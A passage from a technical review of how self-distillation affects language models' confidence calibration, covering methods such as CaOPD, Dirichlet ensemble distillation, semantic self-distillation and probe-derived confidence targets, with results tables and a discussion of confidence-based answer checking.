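| Olmo-3-7B, tools | none | 54.4 | 0.911 | 0.367 | 0.351 |
| | SDFT | 67.6 | 0.981 | 0.304 | 0.503 |
| | SDPO | 68.0 | 0.985 | 0.314 | 0.494 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank and ECE fell in all eight comparisons with the untrained model, contrary to the paper's conclusion that distillation made overconfidence worse. Mean confidence rose every time, but accuracy rose more. With SDFT on science questions, for instance, Qwen3-8B's confidence rose by 7.5 points and its accuracy by 18. Confidence was already very high before self-distillation and was slightly higher afterward.

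The strict ranking score fell in only two of the eight comparisons, and by far the larger fall was on tool use, from 0.396 to 0.085. AUROC adds half the share of tied pairs to the strict score, so the trained model's AUROC on tool use was at most 0.54, and its confidence was almost useless for finding its errors. The untrained model's AUROC could have been anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70, so the size of the loss is unclear.

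The tool-use results are also based on few questions. The accuracies in the SDFT runs are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests a test set of 68 questions. Qwen3-8B's gain from 64.7% to 67.6% would then amount to two more correct answers. Olmo's ranking score rose with the same training.

A comparison with GRPO, a standard RL method that rewards right answers and has no informed teacher, further weakens the case against privileged context. On science questions, GRPO left Qwen3-8B with an ECE of 0.169 and Olmo with 0.353, both worse than under SDPO. On tool use, GRPO's ECE was slightly worse than SDPO's for Qwen and slightly better for Olmo.

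The Salesforce team applied SDFT to Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and mean stated confidence stayed near 1 at every size. The smallest model was right just over half the time. A small model that is as confident as a more accurate one has a larger calibration error, as with the ShuffleNetV1 image student.

The team also describes a "scaling law of miscalibration" across twelve leading models, but the models varied too much to support a law. On the same science questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.027 and GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.080, while several others gave confidences near 1 regardless of their accuracy. Outsiders also don't know how much self-distillation was used to train any of these models.

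### Replacing stated confidence with a measured success rate

The Salesforce team's repair, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), changes the confidence target and otherwise trains as before. The student writes $K$ answers to each question, a checker marks them, and the target is the share that are right:

$$\hat\mu(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k$$

CaOPD replaces the confidence in the student's response and the one in the teacher's prompt with the fraction of the student's answers that are correct. If the student gets three of eight answers right, both confidences become 0.375, and the teacher no longer has a 1.0 to copy. The student generates new answers throughout training, so the target confidence rises as the student improves.

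The table gives results without and with this change.

| Model and task | Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | SDFT | 49.1 → 50.0 | 0.486 → 0.266 | 0.387 → 0.599 |
| | SDPO | 80.6 → 80.3 | 0.157 → 0.141 | 0.571 → 0.669 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | SDFT | 67.6 → 70.6 | 0.321 → 0.228 | 0.085 → 0.555 |
| | SDPO | 66.2 → 70.9 | 0.298 → 0.133 | 0.504 → 0.573 |
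| Olmo-3-7B, science | SDFT | 45.2 → 44.8 | 0.429 → 0.176 | 0.397 → 0.568 |
| | SDPO | 63.0 → 64.0 | 0.286 → 0.241 | 0.505 → 0.654 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | SDFT | 67.6 → 72.1 | 0.304 → 0.177 | 0.503 → 0.580 |
| | SDPO | 68.0 → 67.6 | 0.314 → 0.180 | 0.494 → 0.562 |

Calibration and ranking improved in every row with no clear loss of accuracy, but sizable calibration errors remained. On tool use, the Qwen model trained with SDFT and CaOPD still had an ECE of 0.228. Its mean confidence of 0.699 nearly matched its accuracy of 70.6% only because confidences that were too high and too low cancelled out in the mean. The 0.6-billion-parameter model overcorrected and became underconfident, stating a mean confidence of about 0.3 while being right about 58% of the time.

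CaOPD gives every response to a question the same target. For the question that the student solves 40% of the time, both right and wrong answers get a confidence near 0.4. The model therefore learns to recognise hard questions, which helps in deciding which ones to pass to a larger model, but it doesn't learn to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

SDPO already generates several answers per question, so CaOPD only adds the work of checking them. With SDFT, the student has to generate the $K$ answers as an extra step. Four or fewer answers left the model overconfident, while eight were enough. With one answer, the target is always 0 or 1, so the student is never trained on an intermediate value. The deployed model needs no extra samples.

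CaOPD normally needs a way to check answers, but it also worked when the team used a rougher target, the rate at which the student's answers agreed with one the informed teacher wrote. For Qwen3-8B with SDFT, this target gave an ECE of 0.271 on science questions and 0.240 on tool use, only slightly worse than with a checker.

It is less certain that the calibration carries over to other tasks. The Salesforce team says CaOPD teaches models a general skill of judging their own uncertainty. After CaOPD training on tool use, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.358 on science questions, much better than SDFT's 0.599, but its strict ranking score was no better (0.348 compared with 0.353). When trained on science and tested on tool use, it was almost as overconfident as before any training, with a mean confidence of 0.954 and an accuracy of 64.7%. Olmo did somewhat better, improving on SDFT on both measures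 in both directions.

CaOPD did better than SDFT when the model trained on the two tasks one after the other. After training on tool use and then science, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.126 on science questions with CaOPD, compared with 0.513 with SDFT. In the reverse order, the strict ranking score on tool use fell to zero with SDFT but stayed at 0.510 with CaOPD.

Another way to calibrate a model is to reward it for accurate confidence during RL. RLCR does this by subtracting a penalty for miscalibration, such as the Brier score, from the reward for a right answer. In the Salesforce runs, RLCR calibrated models about as well as CaOPD on science questions but worse on tool use. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.143 with RLCR and 0.141 with CaOPD, and Olmo had 0.229 and 0.241. RLCR also lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 points compared with GRPO, and CAR, a similar method, lowered accuracy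 further.

The Salesforce team presents this loss as a basic trade-off between calibration and capability, but the reward itself does not require one. In the simplest version, a model that succeeds with probability $p$ and states confidence $c$ earns on average

$$p-\bigl[p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2\bigr]$$

The best confidence is $c=p$, which gives a reward of $p^2$. This reward still rises with $p$, so the model always gains by being right more often. The lower accuracy probably comes from how the training runs behaved, and better settings might improve it.

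### When token-level entropy collapses

The Salesforce team measured only stated confidence, so its experiments do not directly test the entropy-collapse argument. Zucchet and Linderman measured entropy in Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which they trained on chemistry questions, starting from SDPO's published settings and changing one at a time.

Entropy stayed stable with the default settings, which use a divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL and a teacher whose weights slowly follow the student's, keeping 95% of their old value at each update. Entropy collapsed when Zucchet and Linderman switched to reverse KL or when the teacher was always an up-to-date copy of the student. In both cases, a feedback loop can develop in which the context makes the teacher's predictions more certain, the student learns to match them, and the next teacher starts from that more certain student. Accuracy differed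 by only a few points among the settings that avoided collapse, but each setting was run only once.

The Salesforce team lists reverse KL, the choice that led to collapse here, for its SDPO runs. It is less clear which direction its SDFT runs used, because Zucchet and Linderman found that the original SDFT paper reports reverse KL but its code uses forward KL. If the Salesforce SDFT runs used that code, the entropy-collapse argument would not apply to them as stated.

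A student can also become more certain without learning anything from the solution. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B with a frozen teacher and forward KL, with the student's thinking mode always off. The student's entropy rose when the teacher's thinking mode was on. With the teacher's thinking mode off, the student's entropy fell sharply, and it fell almost identically whether the teacher saw the correct solution or the solution to a different problem, which gave it no information about the answer.

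The student improved more when the teacher saw the irrelevant solution. Its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.6% before training to 67.6%, compared with 59.5% when the teacher saw the correct solution. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) also found that much of the benefit did not depend on the solution. With a thinking teacher, Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points without any reference and 3.1 with a polished solution.

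The loss may explain the fall in entropy. Shrestha and Tessier capped each token's contribution to the KL sum at 0.06 for the thinking teacher and at $10^{-7}$ for the other teacher. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the tokens contribute −0.048 and 0.053 to forward KL. Both contributions are below the 0.06 cap, so both count in full and training moves the student towards the teacher.

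If the cap limits only positive contributions, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' similar set-up, the lower cap switches off the second token's gradient. The loss can then fall only if the 0.55 probability rises further, so the student would grow more certain whatever its teacher had been given. The two teachers also scored responses of different lengths, so the experiment can't separate the effect of thinking mode from the effects of the other settings.

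### Repeated answers that take the same route

Token-level entropy can miss a loss of variety between whole answers, which matters for sampling consistency. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derived the distribution that reverse-KL self-distillation aims at. With $p_0$ for the original model, $y^+$ for a correct demonstration and $\beta$ for the strength of a penalty on moving away from $p_0$, it is

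$$p^*(y\mid x)\propto p_0(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y^+}\left[\log\frac{p_0(y\mid x,y^+)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The exponent is larger for answers that resemble the demonstrations, and most demonstrations use the method the model already prefers. In the two-method example, the odds of A over B rise from 3 to 4.2 without the penalty and to about 3.6 with $\beta=1$. RL with the same kind of penalty would in theory keep the odds at 3, since it rewards both correct methods equally.

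Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs with several valid routes. The self-distilled model did well on its first attempt, but further attempts solved few new problems because they used the same kinds of route. When the researchers removed links so that some of the usual routes no longer worked, the model solved none of the problems. On four sets of science questions, self-distillation again beat GRPO on a single attempt but gained less from repeated attempts.

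As with the narrowed Olmo 3 model, this may make agreement between samples weaker evidence that an answer is right, but Nicolicioiu and colleagues did not measure calibration.

### Fewer expressions of doubt

Privileged context also changes how the teacher writes out its reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong, giving it different amounts of help. They counted how many times it used ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

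| What the model saw | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Its own earlier response, written with the full solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model could see the full solution, its responses were a seventh as long and used doubt words about a third as often per token. This makes sense for a model that can see the answer, but a student that copies the style will stop checking its work even though it can't see the answer. Fine-tuning the same model on 800 correct responses written with the full solution lowered its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning it on 800 correct responses written without help lowered accuracy only to 51.0%.

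Those training responses differed greatly in length, so the loss may come from shorter reasoning. Kim and colleagues therefore ran GRPO with a penalty on the doubt words, which also reduced accuracy, though less than SDPO had. The penalised responses were also shorter. An earlier paper by six of the same researchers, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), reports that fine-tuning on traces without expressed doubt cut Qwen2.5-7B's AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 6.7% and Qwen3-8B-Base's from 16.7% to 3.3%. The test has 30 problems, so these drops amount to two problems and four problems respectively.

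Zhang and colleagues found reasons to doubt that the missing words are the main cause. Informed teachers lowered the probability of words such as "wait" both in the set-up that improved Qwen3-1.7B and in one that made it worse. Weakening the training signal at those words hardly changed how often the student used them. The kind of response the student trained on mattered more. With the same problems and solutions, training on short, direct answers led to gains, while training on long thinking traces led to losses. As with the R1 students, hesitant wording is an unreliable guide to a model's internal confidence.

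SDPO shortened responses in both chemistry and mathematics, but accuracy rose in chemistry and fell in mathematics. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems are. The 2,400 chemistry training questions fall into six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. The mathematics training set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests use unfamiliar ones. A student model can learn six procedures well enough to apply them without reconsidering its approach, but on a new kind of problem it needs to detect when an approach is failing.

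This limits what we can conclude about calibration from the Salesforce results, because their science questions come from the same chemistry benchmark. Confidence rose there too, and ECE improved only because accuracy rose faster. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics runs, SDPO cut the R1 student's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%. They did not measure stated confidence, but if it had risen as it did in chemistry, the student would have become much more overconfident.

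## Students trained to reproduce an expensive uncertainty estimate

Many good uncertainty estimates take too much computation to produce for every question. An ensemble runs several networks, and sampling consistency needs many answers. A developer can instead do this computation once, during training, and teach a student to predict the result in a single pass. *The Illusion of Certainty* does this with success rates as the targets. Other methods derive the targets from the disagreement within an ensemble, the spread of a model's sampled answers or a probe on its hidden states. An ensemble's disagreement describes the teacher's uncertainty, while samples and probes can describe that of the deployed model.

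### What averaging an ensemble loses

Suppose two networks classify a photograph as a cat or a dog. If both give "cat" a probability of 0.5, both predictions indicate that the picture is ambiguous. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, each prediction is fairly confident, and the difference between them suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Ordinary distillation averages the predictions, so the student's target is 0.5 in both cases. Training on the two predictions separately gives the same result, because forward KL is lowest when the student predicts their average.

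Entropy can separate the two cases. With $p_m$ for the prediction of network $m$ and $\bar p$ for the average of all $M$ predictions,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{data uncertainty}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{knowledge uncertainty}}$$

Data uncertainty is the average uncertainty of the networks' individual predictions. Knowledge uncertainty, $I$, is the rest of the total, and it is zero when all the networks agree. The total is 0.69 nats in both examples. When both networks give 0.5, all of it is data uncertainty. When they give 0.9 and 0.1, data uncertainty is 0.33 nats and knowledge uncertainty is 0.37. A student trained on the average prediction can reproduce only the total, as *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) also points out.

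Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, introduced a student that keeps the two parts separate. Instead of one set of probabilities, it outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of probabilities is:

$$\mathrm{Dir}(p\mid\alpha)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_c\Gamma(\alpha_c)}\prod_c p_c^{\alpha_c-1},\qquad \alpha_0=\sum_c\alpha_c$$

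The student outputs one positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class $c$, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The student's probability for a class is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, and $\alpha_0$ controls how tightly the distribution clusters around those probabilities. With $\alpha=(50,50)$, nearly all the probability pairs are close to $(0.5, 0.5)$, and knowledge uncertainty is 0.005 nats. With $\alpha=(1,1)$, every pair is equally likely, so the average is still 0.5 but knowledge uncertainty is 0.19 nats. Training raises the density that the student gives to each network's prediction.

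A Dirichlet distribution cannot match every ensemble. For an ensemble whose members predict 0.9 and 0.1, the best fit has both values of $\alpha$ at about 0.65. This distribution puts extra weight near 0 and 1 but also covers everything in between, and its knowledge uncertainty is 0.26 nats, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble.

Malinin and colleagues distilled ensembles of 100 image classifiers into single networks. The table shows their results on CIFAR-100. The last column measures how well uncertainty separates CIFAR-100 images from scene photographs from the LSUN dataset, using knowledge uncertainty where the model provides it and total uncertainty otherwise.

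| Model | Error (%) | ECE (%) | AUROC for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 30.4 | 9.3 | 0.756 |
| Ensemble of 100 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 0.884 |
| Student of the average | 28.0 | 8.2 | 0.738 |
| Dirichlet student | 27.9 | 4.9 | 0.838 |
| Student of the average, with extra images | 28.2 | 1.9 | 0.806 |
| Dirichlet student, with extra images | 28.0 | 5.6 | 0.865 |

The student of the average gained accuracy from the ensemble but was slightly worse than a single ordinary network at recognising unfamiliar images. The Dirichlet student recovered most of the ensemble's advantage at this task. The extra images came from CIFAR-10 and had the ensemble's predictions instead of labels. They helped both students recognise unfamiliar images. They also made the student of the average better calibrated than either Dirichlet student, but this calibration result did not hold on the other two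 datasets.

Malinin and colleagues used a small artificial dataset of three spirals to show why extra inputs matter. In some regions far from any training point, the ensemble's networks disagreed, but the Dirichlet student had low knowledge uncertainty. Training the student on the ensemble's predictions for a ring of distant points fixed this. A student trained only on the ensemble's predictions for familiar inputs has little information about how the ensemble behaves elsewhere.

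### Dirichlet students for text classification

*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) applied the method to language models, using two teachers based on Mistral 7B. BayesPE gives the model the same question in roughly 10 to 20 different wordings and takes a weighted average of its predictions. Laplace LoRA adds a small set of weights to the model, treats their values as uncertain, and averages the model's predictions over many random draws of those values (10,000 in this study).

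The students were also copies of Mistral 7B, so distillation reduced the number of passes but not the model's size. On Yahoo Answers, where the task is to assign each question to one of ten topics, BayesPE took 9,852 seconds and the Dirichlet student took 268, making the student 36 times faster. On the other three tasks, it was 11 to 17 times faster. A softmax student, trained on the teacher's average prediction, takes almost exactly as long as a Dirichlet student.

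The table shows ECE for both teachers and their students. The Amazon and SST2 task is to decide whether a review is positive, and the YouTube task is to spot spam comments.

| Teacher and task | Teacher | Dirichlet student | Softmax student |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesPE, Amazon | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| BayesPE, SST2 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| BayesPE, YouTube | 0.031 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| BayesPE, Yahoo | 0.194 | 0.042 | 0.123 |
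| Laplace, Amazon | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Laplace, SST2 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Laplace, YouTube | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Laplace, Yahoo | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.009 |

The softmax student was better calibrated in four of the eight comparisons, including three of the four with the Laplace teacher, though some of these gaps were no larger than the variation between runs. The Dirichlet output therefore has no consistent advantage in calibration on familiar inputs. The two students' accuracies never differed by more than a percentage point.

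Several students were better calibrated than their teachers, so they were not perfect copies. Nemani and colleagues attribute the better calibration to early stopping and to the form of the Dirichlet output. They chose when to stop by checking the student against the true labels. For BayesPE on Yahoo, they kept the weights from the first pass through the data, and the large improvement in that case may come partly from stopping before the student had closely copied its overconfident teacher.

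The researchers tested whether students trained on Amazon reviews had higher total uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs from the other three datasets. With the BayesPE teacher, the Dirichlet student's AUROC was 0.82 on SST2, 0.96 on YouTube and 1.00 on Yahoo. The teacher scored 0.40, 0.86 and 0.90, and the softmax student scored 0.45, 0.92 and 0.83.

These figures make the Dirichlet student look better than it is. Entropy can reach 2.30 nats with Yahoo's ten labels but only 0.69 with Amazon's two. The student averaged 2.16 on Yahoo, so the number of labels alone could explain the perfect score. SST2 has the same task as Amazon but a different kind of review, and there is no reason for a model that still answers correctly to be less certain. The student became much less certain on YouTube comments, but 0.57 of its 0.60 nats were data uncertainty. Its knowledge uncertainty was only 0.03 nats, compared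 with the teacher's 0.08, so it treated unfamiliar comments mainly as ambiguous ones.

### The teacher's uncertainty and the student's own

Even an accurate copy of an ensemble's uncertainty can mislead if the student makes different mistakes from the ensemble. A small student can learn that the ensemble's members rarely disagree on questions about capital cities without learning all the capitals. It would then be overconfident, like the ShuffleNetV1 image student that was as confident as its teacher but less accurate.

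The experiments with Dirichlet students hardly test this problem. Nemani and colleagues used students as large as their teachers, and Malinin and colleagues' Dirichlet student was within two points of its ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-100. Huang used students much smaller than their teachers. The small model outputs a set of distributions that contains the large model's distribution with high probability. The guarantee covers the large model's prediction, not the correct answer, and Huang concludes that a compact model still cannot make reliable decisions on every input.

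A developer can avoid the mismatch by building the target from the deployed model's own behaviour. If the model gets fewer questions right, its samples or success rates can reflect that.

### Predicting the spread of a model's own answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. A second model compares every pair of answers and groups those that imply each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The entropy is computed over these groups so that differences in wording don't count as uncertainty. This requires many samples and comparisons for each question.

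In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the spread of a language model's answers before the model writes anything. For each of 4,000 training questions, they sampled 32 answers, turned each into a vector that represents its meaning, and reduced the vectors to 16 dimensions. The small network takes the language model's hidden state at the last token of the question and outputs a mixture of up to ten bell-shaped distributions over possible answer vectors. Training increases the likelihood of the sampled answers under this mixture.

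The uncertainty score is the mixture's order-2 Rényi entropy,

$$H_2(q)=-\log\int q(z)^2\,dz$$

where $q(z)$ is the predicted density at vector $z$. The integral is the continuous counterpart of the chance that two independent answers match. A formula gives its exact value for this kind of mixture, so the deployed system needs no samples.

Phillips and colleagues tested seven language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting wrong answers. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and MMLU covers school and professional subjects. The models answered the MMLU questions without seeing the answer options.

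| Signal | Answers sampled per question in use | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Spread of the answer vectors | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Semantic self-distillation | none | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | none | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | none | 0.771 | 0.679 |

On TriviaQA, the student slightly outperformed the spread it had learned to predict. One reason is that the measured spread is zero whenever all 32 answers agree, even if they are wrong, while the student can still assign such questions different levels of risk. Reducing the vectors to 16 dimensions had also weakened the teacher. With 128 dimensions, the measured spread reached an AUROC of 0.757, while the student stayed at about 0.70. Both simple probes did better than the student at this task.

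Performance depended on fidelity, which Phillips and colleagues define as the rank correlation, across test questions, between the student's predicted entropy and the measured spread. On TriviaQA, average fidelity was 0.60 for Ministral 8B, 0.42 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.32 for Qwen3 4B, and average AUROC followed the same order, at 0.72, 0.71 and 0.66. Across models and settings, fidelity and AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.65. The points are not independent, because each model appears in several settings, but the correlation supports the researchers' advice to check fidelity on held-out questions before relying on a student. Larger student networks hardly helped, which suggests that the hidden state they used or the amount of training data limited performance.

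The student predicts the language model's own uncertainty, but how well it does so depends partly on how familiar the questions are. Students tested on the dataset they had not trained on lost 0.04 to 0.05 of AUROC on average. Those trained on TriviaQA and tested on MMLU scored only 0.57 to 0.60.

The predicted mixture can also be used to score a particular answer. These scores distinguished a model's answer from an answer to a different question with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.62, because a plausible wrong answer often lies close to the right one.

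Sampling 32 answers per training question takes a lot of compute when models write long solutions. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) sample only two answers and record whether they agree, as a 1 or a 0. One record gives little information about a single question, but if answers with a similar score agree on 70% of questions, their average self-consistency is about 0.7. A predictor fitted to many pairs can then estimate self-consistency from one response. They tested nine models, including two DeepSeek-R1 students and five Qwen3 models.

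Their method guarantees calibration to self-consistency if the training questions resemble those in use, but not calibration to the truth. With $C$ for the stated confidence, $S$ for self-consistency and $Z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z\mid C]-C\bigr|\;\le\;\bigl|\mathbb{E}[S\mid C]-C\bigr|+\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z-S\mid C]\bigr|$$

More pairs of answers can shrink only the first term on the right-hand side. If a model repeats the same answer 90% of the time on a group of questions but answers only 40% of them correctly, the second term is 0.5, and a perfect predictor of self-consistency is overconfident by 50 percentage points.

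### Training the model to state the estimate

These predictors are separate components, and many need access to hidden states. A developer can instead train the language model to write the estimate as its verbalised confidence, which works through any interface that returns text.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence in its answers. For each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, the target confidence ranged from 5% if none of ten sampled answers were right to 95% if all ten were. The preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the most common answer was right. Nearly all the targets were then high, and the model learned to write 95% almost every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

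Adding the other 893 questions raised AUROC to 0.774. This second attempt was exploratory, since Cacioli designed it after seeing the first one fail. The model gave only two confidence values, and was right 22% of the time when it gave 5% and 77% of the time when it gave 95%. Its confidence had become useful for ranking answers but was still about 18 points off at both levels. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points. The wrong answers in the training text probably did not cause this drop, because accuracy had fallen by as much without them. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

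Probe-SD, the method in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, takes its targets from a linear probe that reads the hidden state after the model's reasoning and just before its answer. The researchers trained the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, both distilled models, using four sets of factual questions. The probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the model's verbalised confidence. On EntityQuestions, which was not used to train the probe, Qwen3-14B's verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.529 and the probe had an ECE of 0.014.

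To transfer this calibration to the text, the researchers sampled 20 responses to each training question and replaced every stated confidence with the probe's score. In one response, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The researchers changed the 85 to the probe's score of 66 and left the rest of the text unchanged. They used another model to discard responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number, then fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

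The table compares targets on the three datasets outside the training domain. "Rescaled" means the researchers used TriviaQA to fit a correction to the stated confidence.

| Source of the confidence | Qwen3-14B ECE | Qwen3-14B AUROC | Ministral-3-8B ECE | Ministral-3-8B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.634 | 0.636 |
| The same, rescaled | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.316 | 0.636 |
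| Trained on the share of right answers | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.251 | 0.734 |
| Trained on agreement between samples | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.169 | 0.722 |
| Trained on the probe's score | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.140 | 0.783 |
| Trained on the probe's average per question | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.089 | 0.789 |

The new labels caused nearly all of the improvement. Qwen3-14B still had an ECE of 0.522 after fine-tuning on the same kind of responses with the original confidence numbers left in. A rival method, ConfTuner, trains only the final confidence, based on whether the answer is right. On Qwen3-14B, it had a higher AUROC (0.815) and a slightly higher ECE (0.125). But when its responses also stated a confidence during the reasoning, that number differed from the final confidence by more than 20 points 28% of the time.

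The probe's score was a better target than the measured share of right answers, which is surprising because that share was the more accurate estimate of how often the model succeeded on each training question. The researchers then combined the ranking from one label with the values from the other. The probe's ranking with the success rates' values gave an ECE of 0.145, while the success-rate ranking with the probe's values gave 0.233. The probe's advantage therefore came mostly from how it ordered the responses.

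Their explanation is that the probe computes its score from the model's hidden state, so a student with similar hidden states can learn to reproduce it. A measured success rate also depends on details that the hidden state does not reflect. The student can only memorise these details for each training question, which does not help on new questions. The success rate can therefore be a worse training target than the probe's score, even when it is the better measurement.

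The labels only closely approximate the student's own uncertainty, because the probe reads the finished reasoning model while the student starts from that model's base version. The mismatch is small here because the two models have similar abilities. On Qwen3-14B, accuracy outside the training domain was 25.8% before training and 27.9% afterwards.

Like the success-rate targets, the probe mainly detects hard questions. Among several answers to the same question, its AUROC for identifying the correct ones was about 0.65 for Qwen3-14B, and choosing the highest-scoring answer was hardly better than majority voting. This explains why averaging the scores for each question did no harm and lowered ECE outside the training domain. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a predictor on the hidden state before the solution to match a probe that reads the state after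 it, so a system could estimate its confidence without generating an answer.

Calibration weakened as the questions became less like the training data. Qwen3-14B answered about 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 7% on SimpleQA. Probe-SD cut the model's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.661 to about a fifth of that, which is still a sizable error. On mathematics problems, the original probe still tended to score correct answers above incorrect ones, but its probabilities no longer matched the model's accuracy.

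Neither the probe nor the student detected mistakes that the model made consistently. The researchers asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer in all four, the probe's average confidence was still 0.67, and confidence from the other sources ranged from 0.65 to 0.89.

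## Using a distilled model's confidence to decide which answers get checked

A deployed system usually compares a model's confidence score with a threshold, however the score was obtained. A small model answers every question, the system accepts the answers that pass, and a person or a larger model handles the rest. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested such a cascade for scoring students' work. With Claude models, the cascade cut costs by 76% and median latency by 61% compared with using the larger model for everything, with almost no loss in scoring agreement.

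An invented example shows how distillation can undermine this. A company replaces a teacher with its distilled student but keeps the confidence threshold of 0.9 set for the teacher. The student answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Its confidence exceeds 0.9 on 970 of them, so a human checks only the other 30. Even if all 30 are wrong, the accepted answers contain 270 errors, an error rate of 27.8%. Checking 30 answers chosen at random would leave a rate of about 30%, so choosing them by confidence lowers the rate by at most about two percentage points.

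To get the error rate down to 10%, the company could accept at most 777 answers (700 right and 77 wrong), so someone would have to check at least 223. That minimum assumes the model's confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If 900 of the answers share a confidence of 0.99, any threshold will accept either all 900 or none of them.

### What recalibration can repair

Temperature scaling on the student's own held-out answers can correct the level of its confidence. If answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right 72% of the time, scaling lowers their confidence towards 0.72, and they no longer pass a threshold of 0.9.

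Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that a strictly increasing correction to a single confidence score leaves the available combinations of coverage and risk unchanged. The correction doesn't change how the answers are ranked, so each threshold on the corrected scale accepts exactly the same answers as some threshold on the original scale. The correction helps the deployer choose a threshold, but it doesn't improve the available choices.

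The proof does not cover temperature scaling of several option probabilities, which can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives the top two options 0.60 and 0.40 on one question, and gives the top option 0.65 and three others about 0.12 each on a second question. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.44, so the second question drops below the first. This reordering does not always help. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026), temperature scaling lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC from 0.557 to 0.545 on science questions and from 0.611 to 0.586 on TruthfulQA.

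Stated confidence has a further limit. Shen asked eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a confidence by a positive number, so a confidence above 0.5 always stays above 0.5. If a model always states more than 0.5 but is right less than half the time, its ECE cannot fall below 0.5 minus its accuracy. Platt scaling avoids this limit by adding a constant $b$:

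$$\log\frac{\hat c}{1-\hat c}=a\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}+b$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence and $\hat c$ is the corrected confidence. The table shows some of Shen's results, including those on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions.

| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | ECE as stated | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4 | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
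| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
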